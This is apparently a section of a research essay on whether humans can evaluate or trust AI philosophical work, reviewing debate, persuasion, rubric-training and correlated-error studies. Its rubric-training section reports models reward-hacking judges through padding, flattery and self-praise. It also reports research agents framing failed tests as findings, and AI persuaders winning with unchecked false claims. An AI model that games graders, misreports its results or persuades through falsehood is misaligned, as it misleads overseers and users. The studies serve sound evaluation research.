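Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions whose answers they knew. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, up from 60% without help, and AI judges did so 76% of the time, up from 48%. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that weak AI judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer. But debate was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked.

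A later experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), used disputed factual claims. All five types of judge were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. After a debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, about the same as ordinary AI judges. AI judges given descriptions of human personalities did better, at up to 78.5%.

More recent results on AI judges are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that weak judges benefit from debate, while *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that people benefit and weaker models don't. If the second result holds up, developers can't assume that a weaker model will learn from a debate as a person would.

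These experiments show that debate can pass information from systems to a judge who lacks it. An honest debater can quote the sentence that answers a question about a story, but no such sentence exists for a question like whether we have free will. A philosopher judging a debate about free will may already have read everything the debaters have, though the debaters could still show her an argument she hadn't considered. If she then changed her mind, nobody could tell whether she had moved closer to the truth or had only been persuaded by the better speaker.

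### Judges who reward persuasion

Training a debater to win trains it to persuade, which is a good idea only if the truth is more persuasive than falsehood. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with some of the best human persuaders they could find. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

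The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters then trained for about eight hours with the AI that had beaten them, but were still 4.1 points behind.

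The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups in the study, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt the partner had made things up.

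This is a problem for training AI philosophers on people's approval. Philosophical claims can be harder to check than claims about immigration, since a philosopher can't look up whether conceivability implies possibility. The result is less damaging for debate, because these participants heard only one side. An opponent could have pointed out the false claims, although answering 37 of them would take time. Strict length limits would make that quicker, but nothing in the study suggests they would help listeners notice falsehoods. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later.

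### Experts reading AI research

People might judge better if they were experts and had time to read carefully. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two unpublished papers on machine learning. They gave each paper's central question to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computers for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

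One paper got a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and both were clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they abandoned promising ideas after small tests and presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, wrote that his agent had tried a few signals and concluded that no useful signal existed, which he called a "'proof by example' fallacy". Another run, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in similar ways.

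The AI reviews of the agents' drafts offer more support for the idea that judging research is easier than producing it. Each agent could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The reviewer raised many of the same problems as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have redesigned the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better researchers. They also note that because both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. In the Counterexample Game, the judge model was instead too lenient, accepting far more than people did.

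The AI reviewer also listed fatal problems alongside trivial ones, so the agents gave them similar weight. A human expert would have said which problem to fix first. Ranking problems this way is close to what Cooper's group calls centrality, and a philosopher needs the same skill to tell a refutation from a quibble.

The human grades may have been somewhat unfair, because the graders knew that AI had written the papers and had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. But ordinary peer review is hardly a better standard. When NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. Philosophy is presumably harder to judge, because experiments can settle many disputes in machine learning. The graders in this study could be so specific because they had spent months on the same questions. They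 were judging work that they could do better themselves, so their confidence is weak support for the optimistic premise.

### An experiment that could settle it

People can recognise some philosophy that they couldn't have produced, such as a good counterexample. Nobody knows whether they could still do so when an AI system is much better than they are at making a bad argument look good. Carlsmith's planted mistakes offer the most direct test, and Bowkis and colleagues helpfully suggest also choosing tasks that experts can grade but other people can't.

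Experimenters could take philosophical arguments whose reasoning specialists accept, and make copies with one subtle mistake, such as a word that changes its meaning halfway through. They would recruit judges who can't tell the copies from the originals unaided. For each argument, one AI system would defend it and another would attack it, and a judge would then decide whether to accept it. The test must include the originals because a judge who rejected everything would catch every planted mistake. The experimenters should then repeat the test with stronger and stronger debaters. If the judges' accuracy kept rising, that would be good evidence for the optimistic premise. If it began to fall, the debaters' ability to persuade would be outgrowing the judges' ability to evaluate what they heard.

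Planted mistakes may be easier to find than natural ones, so a mistake that philosophers missed would also be worth testing. The contradiction in Gödel's notes is a good candidate. Researchers could train a system only on text written before LEO-II found the contradiction in 2013, and see whether a debate leads people to the faulty definition. That would be expensive, and philosophy has few mistakes that everyone now accepts as mistakes.

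Even excellent results would mainly show that people can spot errors of reasoning. Nobody can make a flawed copy of a premise such as the claim that zombies are conceivable, because specialists don't agree on whether the original is flawed. People who passed these tests could reasonably trust themselves to catch an AI philosopher's bad inferences, but their judgement of its premises would still be untested.

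## Whether skill at checkable problems carries over, and what agreement between AI systems shows

People who can't fully judge an AI system's philosophical work may still have reasons to trust it. The system might be excellent at problems whose answers they can check, or several systems might have reached the same conclusion. We often trust human experts for similar reasons. Researchers have begun to measure how well these reasons justify trusting AI systems.

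### The contrast with mathematics

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of problems, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. According to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026), Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved.

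OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the earlier set, with their solutions. But five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were among the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld, so leaked answers can't explain all of the early progress.

Much of mathematics is still too hard for AI systems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems and a budget of $300 for each. A system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

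AI gains are uneven even in fields where answers can be checked. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the software index, 164 to 167. But the journalist Kevin Roose, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thinks almost nobody is taking seriously the possibility that models will get through every discipline as they are getting through mathematics.

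Philosophy has no equivalent of FrontierMath, where a perfect score means that every answer is right. The closest measure is how well a model's grades for arguments match those of Cooper's group. In the 2025 ranking, GPT-3.5 Turbo did only slightly better than random guessing, while GPT-5's loss was less than half that of random guessing. This is substantial progress, but towards agreement with a few human raters.

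### With and without extended reasoning

Developers seem to train extended reasoning mostly on mathematics and programming. If it also helps with philosophy, models should judge arguments better when they use it. Cooper and colleagues tested this on ten pairs of models. The table shows each model's ranking loss (lower is better).

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
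| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.142 | 0.149 |
| Mistral Medium / Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| Mistral Small / Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

Six did better with extended reasoning, three did worse, and one scored the same. The average improvement was about 0.001. The 95% confidence intervals extend 0.016 to 0.024 on either side of each score, so none of these differences is strong evidence that extended reasoning helps or hurts, though it could still have a modest benefit.

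Cooper and colleagues were somewhat surprised, because they think longer reasoning can improve scores on this task. Their best guess is that training on easily verified answers doesn't generalise to conceptual questions.

The table is weaker evidence for that guess than it seems. The Claude and Gemini rows compare the same model with extended reasoning on and off, so both versions had the same training. If practice at mathematics had made Opus 4.1 a better judge of arguments, both versions would have benefited and their scores would still be close. The Qwen and Mistral rows do compare separately trained models, and their results are just as mixed. The models also wrote out some analysis with extended reasoning off. The experiment therefore mostly measures whether more reasoning while judging helps, not whether mathematical training carries over.

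However, models that are stronger in general also judge arguments better. Within each company, newer models usually beat older ones and expensive models usually beat cheap ones, as one would expect if philosophical competence comes with general intelligence. But a new model may differ from the old one in its size, training text, human feedback and practice at mathematics, and the ranking doesn't show which of these made it better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model without extended reasoning, had a loss of 0.103. It matched GPT-5 mini and did better than o1, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, which had a loss of 0.122. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's skill at judging arguments probably didn't come mainly from practice at long mathematical reasoning.

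Other researchers have changed only the training. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares models that learned mathematics from rewards with models that learned it by imitating worked solutions. The first group transferred their skill to other tasks much better, while the second often got worse outside mathematics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the extent of such transfer as still "actively debated". Its experiments train two models on 48,000 mathematics problems and test them on subjects such as coding and planning. Success at planning would show that the training helps beyond mathematics, but because it is usually clear whether a plan works, it would not show whether the model can tell a good objection to utilitarianism from a bad one.

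### Training on rubric scores

If mathematical skill doesn't carry over, developers could train models on philosophy directly, using a judge model and a rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, developed this method for medicine and science. Each question has its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, and the judge decides whether an answer meets each one. The reward is:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

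Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A rubric for an essay on the zombie argument might look like this, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to essential, important and optional criteria and to pitfalls:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| States the premises correctly | 1.0 | yes |
| Distinguishes two senses of "conceivable" | 0.7 | no |
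| Gives an example | 0.3 | yes |
| Avoids misdescribing physicalism | 0.9 | yes |

The reward is 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76. In training, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and the answers with above-average rewards become more likely.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating. Compared with training on a judge's ratings without a rubric, this improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

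Language models wrote most of the rubrics, usually with a reference answer. In a smaller comparison on HealthBench, models trained with such rubrics scored 35.9%. Models trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0%, and those trained without rubrics scored 23.9%. A rubric for an essay on free will would have to be written without a reference answer, so 32.0% is the relevant score. It is encouraging, though a model writing a medical rubric can still draw on a great deal of settled medical knowledge.

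### Learning to please the grader

A model could meet the criterion about "conceivable" by explaining the two senses. It could also write that "conceivable" has several senses without saying what they are, and the judge might accept that. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. The biases include preferences for long answers, flattery, and text in which the model claims its answer is good. Training raises the total score, so if bias is easier to raise than quality, the model will learn to exploit the bias.

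Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by having three strong models recheck the judge's decisions. Early in training with a weak judge in medicine, all three rejected 39% of the criteria the judge had newly marked as satisfied, and this rose to 65% later. With a strong judge, they rejected 15 to 21% throughout. Common errors included accepting half of a two-part requirement and giving credit for merely mentioning the right topic.

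A better judge didn't solve the problem, because the rubric was incomplete. After the model was trained with the strong judge, graders who used the rubric preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of medical questions. When the same kinds of grader compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and little of it penalised errors or padding.

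Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern over time. In their medical experiment, the training judge's score kept rising, reaching 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. They reduced the damage by ignoring a random selection of criteria at each step, so that no single trick always worked. In their science experiment, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 57.4% with this change and 50.4% without it. Even with the change, the score fell 16 points from its peak.

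These results don't show that rubric training would fail in philosophy. Cooper's rubric scores correctness and dead weight, which should discourage padding. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, also describes work in which combining verifiable rewards with rubric scores did better than using either alone. The greater difficulty is knowing when to stop training. Yang and colleagues could see the decline because they had a stronger judge and a subject with settled facts. A model trained to write about free will could get steadily higher scores from its judge without getting better at philosophy, and a stronger judge might score its essays highly too.

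### Why agreement counts as evidence

If two people measure a field separately and both get 412 metres, they are probably right, because it would be a coincidence for both to make the same mistake. If one of them copied the other, the second measurement adds no evidence that the figure is right.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, which seem equally likely at first, and each of several AI systems is right about such questions 70% of the time. If three independent systems all give the same answer, the chance that it is correct is:

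0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%

Now suppose that on half of all questions the systems don't think separately, but all repeat whatever their shared training text suggests. That answer is also right 70% of the time. The chance is then:

(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7³) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7³ + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3³) ≈ 76%

| Systems that all agree | Independent | Shared text on half of questions |
|---|---|---|
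| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 93% | 76% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 71% |

In the last column, agreement among ten systems is weaker evidence than agreement among three. Ten systems that reached their answers independently would rarely be unanimous, so when all ten agree, there is a 97% chance that they are repeating the same text.

The 70% is also an assumption, and nobody can measure it for questions about free will. If the systems were right about some kind of moral question only 40% of the time, agreement between three independent systems would be evidence against their answer, which would have a 23% chance of being correct.

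### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models share much of their training text, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that they also share many mistakes. The study compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

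The random baseline exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and independent people would choose them too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a fairer baseline, estimating from other models how often wrong answers to each question would match. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, their agreement may therefore become less informative about the questions they still get wrong.

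Forecasting allows a rough comparison with people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts helps as much as averaging this many independent ones:

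n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

Taking a majority vote among AI models doesn't reliably correct for errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Some of that gap may only reflect weaker models outvoting a better one. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but identifying which one requires an answer key, which philosophers don't have.

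Shared mistakes also affect models that judge other models. Kim and colleagues showed that a judge using its own answers as the key accepts another model's wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong whenever their own answers differed. If each AI system in a chain graded its successor this way, it would penalise the successor's improvements.

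### Near-identical answers to open questions

Philosophical questions aren't multiple-choice, so open-ended answers may be more relevant. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed that different models produce strikingly similar text. In its best-known example, researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

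*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. A weaver appeared in only 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, and there were many rarer comparisons. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics tested.

Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that the original study measured similarity by comparing answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to differ. They found that 20 to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question still counted as highly similar by the original standard. Pairs in the original study met that standard two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Nobody collected answers from people, who might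 also say that time is a river. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

A model's rarer answers are useful for philosophy, because a user who asks for unusual objections may get some. But they don't make the common answer more trustworthy. If 80% of a model's essays defend the same view of personal identity, the reason might be a good argument or a popular phrase.

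### Shared starting points

A critic can accept that the systems reason well and still doubt that their agreement is evidence of truth. In the simulations of reflective equilibrium, people who followed the same method often ended with different principles because they had started with different judgements. So systems that reason well may agree just because they started with similar judgements.

Nearly all AI systems learn which cases seem wrong or odd from human writing. Ten of them might agree that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge, because most people who wrote about the case thought so. None of them has necessarily made a mistake. But ten systems trained on the writing of a society of committed consequentialists might reason just as carefully and agree on the opposite.

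Cooper and colleagues noticed this problem in themselves. When rating thought experiments, they tried to consider what others would find intuitive, but their own intuitions still influenced their scores. Whether people find a thought experiment compelling is often closely related to whether they already accept its conclusion. Still, such cases caused only a small part of their disagreements.

Agreement between AI systems can still be evidence when the systems share starting points. All reasoning relies on assumptions, and nobody dismisses theorems because mathematicians share axioms. If the aim is philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, as Carlsmith wants, then starting from human judgements is an advantage, and agreement may show where those judgements lead. Agreement is much weaker evidence about what is right regardless of what humans think.

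Disagreement between AI systems is more informative than agreement. If systems with so much in common give different answers about philosophical zombies, differences in background explain the dispute less easily than they would between two people. The disagreement suggests that existing writing doesn't settle the question.

### Experiments that could decide

Researchers could test whether skill at mathematics carries over to philosophy by giving two copies of a model the same amount of extra training, one on mathematics with automatic checks and the other on something unrelated to reasoning. Both copies would then judge the same new philosophical critiques and write some of their own for human experts to grade. If the first copy improved much more at these tasks, and the result held for larger models, that would strongly support the view that philosophical competence comes with general reasoning.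 If it improved only at mathematics, developers would need training aimed at philosophy.

Developers could test rubric training by leaving whole topics out of it. They might train a model on graded arguments about ethics and free will, then have philosophers who had never seen the rubric compare the model's essays on consciousness from before and after training. They should also compare essays from throughout training, since in medicine a model's answers improved for a while before they got worse.

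To test what agreement between AI systems shows, researchers need systems that were trained differently. They could remove every discussion of Gettier's paper and its successors from one system's training text and see whether it still denies that Smith, in Gettier's cases, has knowledge. If it did, and also came up with such cases without help, its agreement with philosophers would count for more than that of a system trained on the paper. It would still have learned the word "know" from people, so researchers should also vary the systems' starting judgements. They could train some systems to begin with consequentialist reactions to the trolley cases and others with the usual reactions, then have all of them reflect on the same arguments. If the systems converged, a shared starting point could not easily explain it, though arguments that favoured one side might. If each group kept its original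 view, the present agreement between language models about such cases would mostly be evidence of what people have written.
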